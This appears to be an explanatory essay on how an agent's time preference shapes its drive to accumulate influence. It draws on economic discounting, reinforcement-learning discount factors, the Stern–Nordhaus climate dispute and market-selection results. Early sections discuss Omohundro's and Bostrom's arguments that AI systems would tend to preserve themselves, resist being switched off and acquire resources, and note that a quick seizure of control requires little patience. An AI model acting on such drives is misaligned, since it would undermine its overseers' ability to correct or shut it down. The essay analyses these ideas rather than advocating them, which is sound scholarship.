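# How an agent's time preference affects its drive to accumulate long-run influence

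## What is time preference, and why would it affect the pursuit of influence?

Time preference is the weight an agent gives to an outcome based on when it happens. An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a government, or an AI system. An impatient agent gives little weight to later rewards, while a patient one values a benefit in thirty years nearly as much as the same benefit tomorrow. Economists use the idea to explain why people save, and computer scientists build a version of it into programs that learn from reward.

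Influence, or power, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals later, through resources, options or control over others. Gaining it usually means giving something up now for a benefit afterwards. Someone who saves half their salary or spends years cultivating allies, for example, gives up present enjoyment for a stronger position. How much they value that position depends on how much they care about the years when it will be useful.

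Economists have linked time preference to the accumulation of wealth since 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae tried to explain why some nations were richer than others. Adam Smith had attributed the difference to the amount of labour a nation puts into producing capital. Rae thought that amount depended on a psychological trait, "the effective desire of accumulation". As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Rae thought that concern for one's heirs and habits of self-restraint strengthened this desire, while the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures weakened it. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all these motives into a single number, the discount rate. Economists adopted his formula almost at once, although Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the formula requires.

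### Measuring patience

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will ever arrive. They reserve "time preference" for the preference for having utility sooner, where utility is how good an outcome is for the agent. The pure rate of time preference, δ, measures this preference as the yearly rate at which later wellbeing or utility loses weight only because it comes later. At a δ of 1 percent, wellbeing a century from now has 37 percent of the weight of wellbeing today, and at 3 percent it has about 5 percent. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes δ from the discount rate on consumption, which also reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and will gain less from each extra unit.

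Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, uses a discount factor, γ, instead. This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay, so a reward t steps away is worth γ^t times its face value. With yearly steps, γ equals 1/(1 + δ), so a discount rate δ of 1 percent gives a γ of about 0.990. Training often proceeds in episodes. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the training process adds up reward, such as one complete game of chess.

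Both numbers describe exponential discounting, in which weight falls by the same proportion at every step. People and animals often discount hyperbolically, steeply at short delays and gently at long ones. For an exponential discounter, the weights on the current step and all later ones (1 + γ + γ² + …) add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. A γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps, 0.99 gives 100 and 0.999 gives 1,000.

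The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. For an agent with γ at 0.99, about 37 percent of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share of the weight. The same agent has to look 459 steps ahead to cover 99 percent of it.

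Converting these figures into time requires knowing how long a step lasts. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 seconds with one-second steps and about 100 years with yearly steps. An agent with a lower γ can therefore be more patient, since a γ of 0.9 with yearly steps still gives a horizon of about ten years. Step length also matters when engineers speed up a controller. If a controller with a γ of 0.99 acts ten times a second, its horizon is about ten seconds. Raising its speed to fifty actions a second without changing γ shortens the horizon to about two seconds. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, correct for this by raising γ to the power of the step length. Here the new step is a fifth as long as the old one, so γ becomes the fifth root of 0.99, or about 0.998, which restores the ten-second horizon.

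### What time preference is not

Time preference is different from skill at planning. A building firm that invoices every month can carry out a ten-year project while caring very little about year ten, and a person who cares deeply about the distant future may be bad at preparing for it. In AI, "time horizon" often refers to the length of task that a system can finish, which is a measure of ability and not of how the system weighs later outcomes against earlier ones. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his experiences except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He could be an excellent planner despite his bizarre attitude to time. Poor imagination can also be mistaken for impatience.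 The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought that people neglect their future wants partly because they fail to imagine them, and someone with that failing would look impatient without being so.

People also confuse expected lifespan with patience. Rae observed that people in healthy places and safe trades were frugal, whereas "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". But a sailor may care about old age as much as a farmer does and save less because he is less likely to reach it. A short life expectancy doesn't always shorten a person's planning horizon either, since people who care about their children have reason to save for years they will not live to see.

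Attitude to risk also affects whether an agent waits, because later rewards are usually less certain. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a stranger who offers a million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million, most of them because they doubt the stranger would pay tomorrow. A risk-neutral agent, one that values a gamble at its average payout, would wait if it put the chance of payment above 91 percent. A cautious agent would want better odds, and an observer who saw only that it took the million might mistake its caution for impatience.

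An agent with a fixed deadline can give full weight to everything before the deadline and none to anything after it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* covers this case alongside ordinary discounting. An exponential discounter always looks equally far ahead, while the future that matters to an agent with a deadline gets shorter with every step.

### Why a risk of loss works like impatience

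Suppose an agent faces a constant chance h per step of losing everything, through death, bankruptcy or shutdown. The probability that it survives to receive a reward t steps away is (1 − h)^t, and it also discounts that reward by γ^t. Multiplying the two gives [γ(1 − h)]^t, so the agent behaves exactly as if it faced no risk and had the lower discount factor γ(1 − h). If γ is 0.99, a 1 percent risk per step lowers the combined factor to 0.980 and cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

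An agent with no time preference can look impatient if it might die at any step. Fedus and colleagues show formally that an agent that discounts by γ in a safe environment assigns the same value to any given way of behaving as an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. Their choices in that setting would therefore not tell them apart. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists both readings of γ, as a preference for sooner reward and as the chance that the process continues. It cautions that the second is accurate only where the agent's situation and actions do not affect that chance.

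Several risks combine in the same way if they are independent. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers people who have no pure time preference but face both their own death and the extinction of humanity. Selfish individuals multiply the two survival chances, because they do not care which event kills them. If the yearly risk is 2 percent for individual death and 1 percent for extinction, their discount factor is 0.970. A family that values its descendants' welfare discounts only for extinction if births exactly replace deaths. So h depends on what the agent cares about as well as on the dangers it faces.

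### Why influence serves many goals

How much this matters for influence depends on how many goals give an agent reason to seek it. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system can have these drives without wanting power for its own sake. For example, a chess-playing machine and a machine searching for a malaria cure can both use more computing power, and neither can achieve much once it is switched off.

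Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His case for self-preservation begins with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". An agent that cared only about the present moment would not have this reason to preserve itself. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage investment in new technology.

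Researchers dispute how widely the thesis applies. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares state Omohundro's claim mathematically, using a model of an agent that allocates resources among separate regions of its world. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results of this kind depend on particular assumptions about the environment. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow finds that rationality biases agents with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires, but does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

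Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. Power is useful for most goals, but two options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a politician's network and a chemist's laboratory are both forms of influence, and neither is simply more than the other. The claim that power is useful for most goals predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would help it achieve almost any goal. That seems right, and it suggests that the amount of power an agent could gain matters a good deal, which simple arithmetic confirms.

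### When gathering first pays

Take an agent that can earn 1 unit of reward per step, starting now. Alternatively it can earn nothing for k steps while it gathers money, skills or control, and then earn m units per step for ever. Starting now is worth 1 + γ + γ² and so on, or 1/(1 − γ). Gathering first is worth γ^k × m/(1 − γ), since that stream is m times as large and begins k steps later. The common factor cancels, and gathering first pays when

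γ^k × m > 1.

The threshold for γ is therefore m to the power −1/k. An agent gathers first if its discount factor is above the figure shown:

| Steps spent gathering (k) | m = 1.1 | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.933 |

More patient agents find more forms of accumulation worthwhile. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.95 will wait at most 13 steps to double its income, compared with 68 steps at 0.99 and 692 at 0.999. Very patient agents will also take on long projects for small gains, such as going ten steps without income for a permanent 10 percent rise, which most other agents would turn down.

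But a large enough reward can make gathering worthwhile even for an impatient agent. With ten steps of gathering, a doubling of income requires a γ above 0.933, while a thousandfold increase requires only 0.501. At that lower threshold, the agent has an effective horizon of two steps and gives the eleventh step about a thousandth of the weight of the present one, which the thousandfold reward offsets. A quick seizure of control would combine a small k with a large m, so it would require little patience.

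Discounting does not make an agent lose interest in gathering over time, either. If the whole choice lies n steps in the future, the values of both options are multiplied by the same γ^n, so their ranking stays the same. Bostrom makes this point about an agent that expands through space. Discounting reduces the present value of the resources it would obtain in the far future, but it reduces the present value of the resources needed to send a probe for them by about as much.

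A deadline affects an agent differently from discounting. If the agent does not discount but stops caring after T more steps, starting now is worth T, at one unit of value per step. Spending k steps gathering influence first, to multiply the value of each later step by m, is worth (T − k) × m. If doubling takes ten steps, gathering is worthwhile only while more than 20 steps remain. Such an agent may accumulate influence eagerly at first but will decline to do so near the end.

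The variable m measures reward, not resources. If reward grows only with the square root of resources, a thousandfold increase in wealth multiplies reward by about 32, and the threshold at ten steps rises from 0.501 to 0.708. For many human goals, reward levels off even faster as resources grow. Bostrom also notes that accumulating resources may not be worthwhile for agents that compete with others of similar power or lack the technology to acquire resources easily.

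If an agent has a chance h of losing everything at each step, its effective discount factor falls from γ to γ(1 − h). Without this risk, an agent with γ = 0.99 would spend ten steps gathering in order to double its income. It would still do so if h were 5 percent, but not if h were 6 percent.

This holds only if the danger is the same on both paths, and influence often makes an agent safer. Suppose an agent does not discount and faces a 10 percent risk at every step. If it starts earning 1 unit per step now, it can expect 10 units in total. If it first spends ten steps building defences that cut the risk to 1 percent and leave its income per step unchanged, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving those steps and can then expect 100 units, for an expected total of about 35. A perfectly safe agent with a γ of 0.9 would make the same choices as this one if the risk were fixed, but it would gain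 nothing from building defences.

The advantage disappears when the danger is great enough. At a 50 percent risk per step, starting now is worth 2 units and building defences only about 0.1, because the agent will almost certainly be gone before they are ready. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude that the greater the threat of human extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it.

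## What did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about, and what does it show?

In October 2006 the British government published the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, written by a team under the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, at a cost of about 1 percent of the world's output each year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had studied the problem for three decades, thought cuts should start small and grow as the world became richer. Both reasoned about a planner who decides how much people should give up today for people in the future. They disagreed mainly about how much weight the planner should give those future people, so their dispute is a test, on the scale of the world economy, of how much patience changes what an agent gives up now.

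### The Ramsey rule

Stern and Nordhaus both used a framework that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Suppose a planner takes one unit of consumption from people today and invests it at a yearly return of r, so that people next year receive 1 + r units. The planner values each of those units less than a unit today, for two reasons. It arrives a year later, so the planner divides its value by 1 + δ. And if consumption grows at a yearly rate g, next year's people are richer and gain less from an extra unit.

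The size of the second effect depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. To someone who consumes twice as much, an extra unit is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. Consumption growth at rate g therefore divides the value of an extra unit next year by (1 + g)^η.

Investing more is worthwhile as long as 1 + r exceeds (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η. But extra investment also makes later people richer, which raises g, and the planner should stop when the two sides are equal. For rates of a few percent, that condition is very nearly

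r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule. Its right-hand side is the discount rate on consumption, the lowest return at which the planner should give up consumption today.

### Two sets of numbers

Stern set δ at 0.1 percent a year and η at 1. In 2006, according to the economist Partha Dasgupta's *Accounting for well-being*, Nordhaus also set η at 1, but his δ started at 3 percent and fell to about 1 percent over 300 years. The 2007 version of DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, used a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, according to Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* (2009). Wellbeing a century away keeps about 90 percent of its weight at Stern's δ and 23 percent at Nordhaus's 2007 δ.

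The discount rate on consumption also depends on η. If consumption grows at 2 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2.1 percent with Stern's numbers and 5.5 percent with Nordhaus's 2007 pair. A unit of consumption a century away then has about 12 percent of the weight of a unit today for Stern's planner and 0.4 percent for Nordhaus's, a ratio of nearly 30. The difference in η explains more of this gap than the difference in impatience (δ) does, a factor of seven compared with a factor of four.

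The 2006 version of DICE gives a cleaner test of δ, because Stern and Nordhaus then agreed on η. Nordhaus estimated the damage from one more ton of carbon at about $13, compared with about $310 in Stern's central case. When Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's δ, the figure rose to about $150. A slightly more alarming assumption about the worst case raised it to $400. Dasgupta, who reports these results, concludes that Stern's call for immediate action came from his views on fairness between generations more than from new facts about the climate. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, similarly attributes most of Stern's economic results to the near-zero discount rate.

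The timing of the damage explains why δ has so much effect. In one of Stern's more severe scenarios, average losses are below 1 percent of world output in 2050, then reach 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200. Stern's team expressed this damage as the equivalent of losing 14.4 percent of consumption every year from now on. The figure is that high because they discounted the future so little that losses after 2200 count for more than all the losses before then.

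Nordhaus tested Stern's assumptions with an extreme example. He imagined that scientists discover a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards, for ever. He calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to pay 15 percent of a year's world consumption, or about $7 trillion, to remove it. A simpler calculation, with a constant population and an η of 1, gives about 8 percent, which is still a lot to pay to prevent such a small annual loss. The figure is so high because, at Stern's δ, all the years after 2200 together carry about 820 times the weight of the present year, compared with about four times at a δ of 1.5 percent.

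### Prescriptive and descriptive discounting

Stern argued for a low δ on the grounds that the planner should be impartial between generations. Someone born in 2150 will suffer from hunger as much as someone alive now, and being born later seems a poor reason to care less about that suffering. People are often impatient about their own lives, but *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) argues that this does not entitle them to discount the welfare of future generations.

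Stern accepted a positive δ only "to account for the exogenous possibility of extinction", since people who never exist cannot benefit from anything. His rate of 0.1 percent a year implies about a 90 percent chance that humanity survives the next century. Strictly speaking, Stern's planner has no time preference and discounts only for the yearly risk of extinction.

Nordhaus replied that other ethical positions are just as defensible. Each generation might owe the next only as much capital as it inherited, including nature and knowledge, and many values of δ would be consistent with that. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls might aim to make the poorest generation as well off as possible. Since later generations will probably be richer, this would mean consuming more today. In the Ramsey framework, a very high η leads to nearly the same policy, however patient the planner is.

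Beckerman and Hepburn raise a different objection in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*. They criticise Stern for ignoring agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume in which people may give more weight to those close to them than to strangers. They think this ethic probably matches public attitudes around the world. It could justify caring less about remote descendants. But it discounts by closeness of relationship, not by time, so a stranger alive today might count for as little as one born in 2150.

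Stern derived δ and η from ethical principles, an approach economists call prescriptive discounting. Nordhaus favoured descriptive discounting, which fits the two parameters to observed interest rates and returns. If capital returns 5.5 percent and consumption grows at 2 percent, for example, an η of 1 requires a δ of 3.5 percent, while a δ of 0.1 percent requires an η of 2.7. Nordhaus objected that Stern had chosen low values for both.

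Market returns also matter in practice, because if ordinary investments earn 5.5 percent, people can help their descendants more by making those investments first than by cutting emissions for a 2.1 percent return. Nordhaus therefore favored building up machines, skills and technology now and spending more heavily on the climate once the world was richer. He too was proposing to save for the future, by gathering resources first and using them later, so the dispute was not simply about whether to save.

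Governments have used both approaches. Until 2003 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, discounted public projects at the return the money would have earned in the private sector. It then switched to a rate calculated from δ, η and g.

Descriptive discounting matches a model to markets, but that does not make the resulting distribution of income desirable. Barrage and Nordhaus, who use this approach, acknowledge the problem in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, their April 2023 working paper on a new version of DICE. They compare themselves to a marine biologist, who passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. But economists also use DICE to work out the best climate policy, and a description of what people do is not enough for that.

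Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, adds that many discussions of discounting give too little attention to how large the damage could be and overlook problems with market information. Large damage matters because the discount rate depends on growth. If climate change made consumption shrink by 1 percent a year, a planner with a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2 would have a discount rate of minus 0.5 percent, and would value a future unit of consumption more than a present one. Market information is a problem partly because people not yet born cannot lend or borrow. Smith observes that the choice between the two approaches is itself an ethical question, so no measurement can settle it.

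### Dasgupta's saving rate

Nordhaus quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans's warning against choosing a discount rate before knowing what it implies. Dasgupta examined what Stern's choices imply for saving. He largely accepted Stern's δ but objected to the η of 1, which he thought showed too little concern for how wellbeing is distributed.

His example is an economy in which capital always earns the same return r, however much of it there is. Output is then r times the stock of capital. If people save a share s of output, capital grows at the rate s × r, and so does consumption. Putting g = sr into the Ramsey rule gives r = δ + ηsr, and therefore

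s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With a return of 4 percent and Stern's values, the best saving rate is 3.9/4, or 97.5 percent. Dasgupta called this "patently absurd", since Britain was then saving about 15 percent. People would consume a fortieth of what they produced. Their consumption would grow by 3.9 percent a year, but would take about 107 years to overtake consumption in an otherwise identical economy that saved 15 percent throughout.

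The same formula gives very different answers for other planners and other returns:

| Planner | δ | η | Saving at r = 2% | Saving at r = 4% | Saving at r = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Stern's δ with a higher η | 0.1% | 2 | 47.5% | 49% | 49% |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 12.5% | 31% | 41% |
| Nordhaus's starting δ, 2006 | 3% | 1 | none; uses up capital | 25% | 62.5% |

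The two planners with a δ close to zero save a share close to 1/η whether capital earns 2 percent or 8 percent. The return matters much more for less patient planners. A planner with a δ of 3 percent and an η of 1 would run down its capital at a return of 2 percent, but at 8 percent it would save more than the planner with a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2. A lower δ always raises saving if nothing else changes, but differences in η or in the return can easily outweigh this effect.

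### Diminishing returns

Dasgupta's result depends on the assumption that capital never becomes less productive as it accumulates. Kenneth Arrow and Martin Weitzman had made similar arguments on the same assumption. Smith replies that the assumption is implausible for physical capital. A haulage firm's first lorry is worth more to it than its hundredth, and most models of the economy, including DICE, have diminishing returns of this kind.

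With diminishing returns, heavy saving eventually defeats itself. As capital piles up, r falls until it equals δ + ηg, where g now depends on improvements in productivity and not on how much people save. After that, people need to save only enough to replace worn-out capital and keep pace with growth. The long-run saving rate is

s = α(x + n + d)/(d + δ + ηx),

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, x is the growth of productivity, n is population growth and d is the rate at which capital wears out. In the standard model this can never exceed α, which is usually about 30 percent. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, population is constant and capital wears out at 5 percent a year, Stern's values give just under 30 percent and Nordhaus's 2007 values give 20 percent.

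Smith found a similarly small gap in the 2007 version of DICE. With Stern's original values, the best saving rate never exceeded 32 percent. With an η of 2, which Stern said in 2008 he would have chosen in hindsight, it never exceeded 26 percent. In 2155 the rates were 26 percent with Stern's original values, 24 percent with his revised values and 21 percent with Nordhaus's.

The choice of δ still had a substantial effect on climate policy. To separate the causes, Smith first held saving at 22 percent and replaced Nordhaus's δ with Stern's, keeping η at 2. The best rate of emissions cuts rose because the planner now cared more about damage far in the future. Smith then let saving adjust, which changed the rate of cuts by only 1 percentage point on average. In this model, a more patient planner saves slightly more in total but spends much more on investments that take a long time to pay off.

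Smith's reply shows that a low δ does not imply absurd saving in an economy like ours, but it does not refute Dasgupta's arithmetic. Smith notes that Arrow wanted a δ that would give morally acceptable saving under any physically possible technology. By that standard, Dasgupta's example still counts against Stern's pair of values. The constant-return case also matters for agents whose opportunities differ from a national economy's. Money, territory and control over others may or may not bring diminishing returns, so each case has to be checked.

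### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Economists have come closer to agreeing on the overall discount rate than on its parts. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 200 experts on the rate for long-term public projects. More than three-quarters found the median answer of 2 percent acceptable, although they disagreed about the right figure and how to reach it. Only a minority gave answers that fitted the simple Ramsey rule, so many of the experts evidently considered other factors, such as risk.

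Nordhaus's model has moved towards lower rates. In the April 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus cut δ from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5, because market interest rates had fallen. The average discount rate for the rest of the century fell from 4.2 to 3.9 percent. For the published version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) switched to a method that separates risk from time. They assumed a risk-free return of 2 percent and an extra 5 percent for bearing economy-wide risk. They judged that climate investments share about half of that risk, which gives a near-term rate of 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 percent.

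More than half of that rate therefore compensates for risk. Apart from a correction for uncertain growth, the remaining 2 percent is the sum of δ and ηg, so impatience, δ, must be small. If consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year and η is 1, for instance, δ can be only about 0.5 percent.

The choice of δ still affects estimates of climate damage. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025) compares published estimates and finds that raising δ by one percentage point lowers the estimated cost of a ton of carbon by $112, and raising η by 1 lowers it by $45.

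Official rates vary between countries, and the British economists Freeman and Groom note that governments often reach different conclusions even after careful study. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives a British rate of 3.5 percent after inflation, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away. The 3.5 percent combines a δ of 0.5 percent, an η of 1, growth of 2 percent and a further 1 percent for catastrophic risk.

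In June 2026 *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended lowering the rate to 3 percent for the first 30 years. Freeman and Groom would keep δ at 0.5 percent, raise η to 1.25 and reduce expected growth to 1.5 percent. Subtracting 0.5 percentage points for possible rare economic disasters gives 1.875 percent. Long-term inflation-linked British government bonds were yielding slightly over 2 percent at the time. The prescriptive and descriptive approaches thus gave almost the same answer, and the review settled on 2 percent plus 1 percent for risk.

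Much of this agreement is due to the level of interest rates in 2026, and it doesn't settle the ethical question. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that some views of welfare require a δ of zero, and that good evidence about society's preferences is scarce. They recommend a full welfare analysis instead of a standard rate for projects with effects beyond 125 years.

### Inferring patience from saving

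The saving formula also shows that an observer can learn little about an agent's patience from how much it accumulates. In Dasgupta's economy, with a return of 4 percent, a planner saves 31 percent of output with a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, with a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 3.12, or with a δ of 2.75 percent and an η of 1. The effective horizons in these cases are about 68, 1,000 and 37 years. To tell the three planners apart, the observer would need to see how they respond when the return changes, or know independently how quickly extra wealth loses its value for them.

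Stern's argument does not establish how much any agent actually discounts the future, because it concerns how a planner ought to value future people. If he is right, a government that discounts heavily is making a moral mistake, but it may continue to do so. Nordhaus's market rates are evidence about actual behaviour, but they reflect the combined choices of many savers, with the rich counting for more than the poor, so we cannot infer any one saver's time preference from them.

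## Do the most patient agents end up with most of the wealth?

Stern and Nordhaus each imagined a single planner who saves for a whole economy. In a real economy, savers with different time preferences trade with one another, and what each saves affects the return the others can earn. Ramsey considered this case on the last two pages of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928).

Ramsey imagined families that live for ever, each with its own discount rate δ, all able to lend or borrow at the same interest rate r. A family with a δ below r gains by postponing consumption, so it saves, and its spending rises every year. A family with a δ above r runs down its capital and then borrows for as long as lenders allow. Ramsey assumed that a finite income could buy all the happiness a family is capable of, so the patient families' spending stops rising once they reach that income. Spending settles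 only when every family has reached one extreme or the other, and society is then divided into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

If extra consumption is always worth something, the result is more extreme, and a single household ends up with all the capital. Robert Becker proved this for households that can save but not borrow, in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). Suppose three households have δs of 1, 2 and 3 percent, and capital becomes less productive as it accumulates. As long as capital earns more than 1 percent, the first household has a reason to save more, which pushes the return down. The other two want to spend their capital once the return falls below their own δ. The economy settles when capital earns exactly 1 percent. By then the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others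 live on their wages.

Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, compare this with Truman Bewley's 1982 result. In Bewley's model, households can borrow freely, and the less patient ones' consumption falls to zero within a finite time because they have pledged all their future wages to pay for earlier spending. So Becker's ban on borrowing protects impatient households from the full consequences of their impatience.

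Becker's result describes a state in which the economy could remain, but does not guarantee that the economy reaches it. When households decide once per period, every impatient household repeatedly runs out of capital. However, economists have constructed one example in which these households always regain some, and another in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out. Mitra and Sorger showed that neither can happen when time is continuous, as in Ramsey's paper, and one household is more patient than all the others. That household owns all the capital from some date onward.

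### Market selection and the survival index

A separate line of research, which began with a question about rationality, reached similar conclusions. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition would eliminate firms that failed to maximise profits. Financial economists later applied the idea to investors, expecting those with poor forecasts to lose their money to those with better ones. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews mathematical tests of this argument, which showed that investors need more than good forecasts to keep their wealth.

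In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, investors follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets. If only one investor both saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and divides those savings according to the true probabilities, that investor eventually owns everything. The reason for saving makes no difference, so a miser would do as well as someone who cares about the distant future. A rational investor can lose everything to an irrational one if caution makes the rational investor's wealth grow more slowly.

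Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combined the relevant traits in one number, the survival index. Only the investor with the lowest index keeps a share of the economy in the long run. For investors whose η stays constant, the index is

δ + ηg + ½e².

Here g is the economy's average growth rate, and e is the error in the investor's estimate of g, divided by the volatility of growth. In this model η also measures risk aversion.

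The first two terms of the index are the right side of the Ramsey rule, so for an investor with accurate beliefs, the index is the discount rate on consumption. The investor with the lowest index keeps saving at returns that lead everyone else to spend.

Patience is only one of three ways to have a low index. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year and both investors have accurate beliefs. An investor with a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2 has an index of 4.1 percent. One with a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 1 has an index of 3.5 percent, and ends up with everything despite being less patient. The first investor has less reason to save because they expect to be richer later and to gain little from extra consumption then. Without growth, ηg would be zero and the more patient investor would end up with everything. This is why attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in the economies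 with bounded output that Blume and Easley describe.

Mistaken beliefs can matter less than small differences in patience. Suppose growth has a volatility of 10 percentage points a year, and an investor overestimates average growth by 1 point. Then e is 0.1, and the error adds half a percentage point to the index. If both have the same η, that investor would still outlast an accurate one whose δ was 1 point higher. Yan likewise finds that slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently wrong beliefs to dominate the market.

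### How long it takes

These results describe the very long run, and how fast wealth concentrates depends on how much the indexes differ. The simplest case is two savers with logarithmic utility (η = 1). Each spends a fraction δ of their wealth each year regardless of the interest rate r, so their wealth grows at r − δ. If both earn the same return and their δs are 1 and 3 percent, the ratio of the patient saver's wealth to the other's grows by about 2 percent a year at any r, or 7.4-fold in a century.

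A patient saver who starts with 1 percent of the wealth has only 7 percent after a century. The saver reaches half after about 230 years and 90 percent after about 340. The table gives the figures for other differences in δ.

| Difference in δ (percentage points) | Growth of the wealth ratio in a century | Years from 1% to half | Years from 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 919 | 439 |
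| 1 | 2.7-fold | 460 | 220 |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 230 | 110 |
| 5 | 148-fold | 92 | 44 |

Few families or institutions keep to one plan for 230 years. Yan's calibrations similarly show that markets are extremely slow to eliminate investors with wrong beliefs. Over a human lifetime, differences in investment returns can easily matter more than patience. In this example, an impatient saver whose investments returned 2 percentage points more each year would keep pace with the patient one indefinitely.

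### Patient funders

Waiting can also increase an agent's influence over a shared project. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) considers funders who support the same public good, such as malaria control, but discount the future at different rates. Each has a fixed budget and cares about the total spent in each period, whoever provides it. In the simplest cases, the patient funder invests everything at first while the impatient one pays for the work. Once the impatient funder has nothing left, the patient one pays for everything.

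The length of the wait depends on the two budgets. Suppose the benefit of spending is logarithmic, the funders commit to their schedules at the start, and their δs are 1 and 3 percent. Total spending must be the same just before and just after the switch, or one of them would gain by moving some money across it. This condition puts the switch at

ln(1 + 3B)/0.03 years,

where B is the impatient funder's budget divided by the patient funder's. With equal budgets the patient funder waits 46 years. If it starts with only 1 percent of the money, it waits about 190 years, by which time it controls all the remaining funds.

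A small patient funder therefore has the most to gain from waiting. Its money would make little difference while a much larger funder is active, but it can later support work that nobody else will pay for. Trammell compares the patient funder's payoff with its payoff if it had to act on a higher discount rate. The ratio typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the initial money approaches zero. The impatient funder also benefits, because it can spend heavily on the early years and leave the later ones to the patient funder.

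Whether philanthropists should behave like this is disputed. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor with $10 billion who can earn 7 percent a year. After a century the fund would hold $8.68 trillion. But if the donor gave the money to poor people now and they invested it, their wealth would grow to the same amount, and they could choose to spend some of it sooner. It is hard to see why they would want a foundation to hold it for them instead.

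Bouchard's other main argument is about the rising cost of saving a life. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million lives today. If poor countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the whole $8.68 trillion would save fewer than 1.2 million. The comparison depends heavily on the forecast cost, since waiting would save more lives if that cost stayed below about $4.8 million. Bouchard also warns that a foundation may not survive for a century, and cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who observes that most Western democracies prohibit this kind of philanthropy.

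Trammell replied that the case for waiting assumes that beneficiaries discount their own future wellbeing or care too little about their descendants. A donor who gives every generation equal weight would then save more for them than they would save themselves. The argument does not require waiting exactly a century, and it allows for some yearly risk of losing the money. Trammell's reply answers Bouchard's first objection only if the donor is entitled to overrule the recipients' time preference, much as Stern thought a government should not adopt its citizens' impatience.

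### Patience in bargaining

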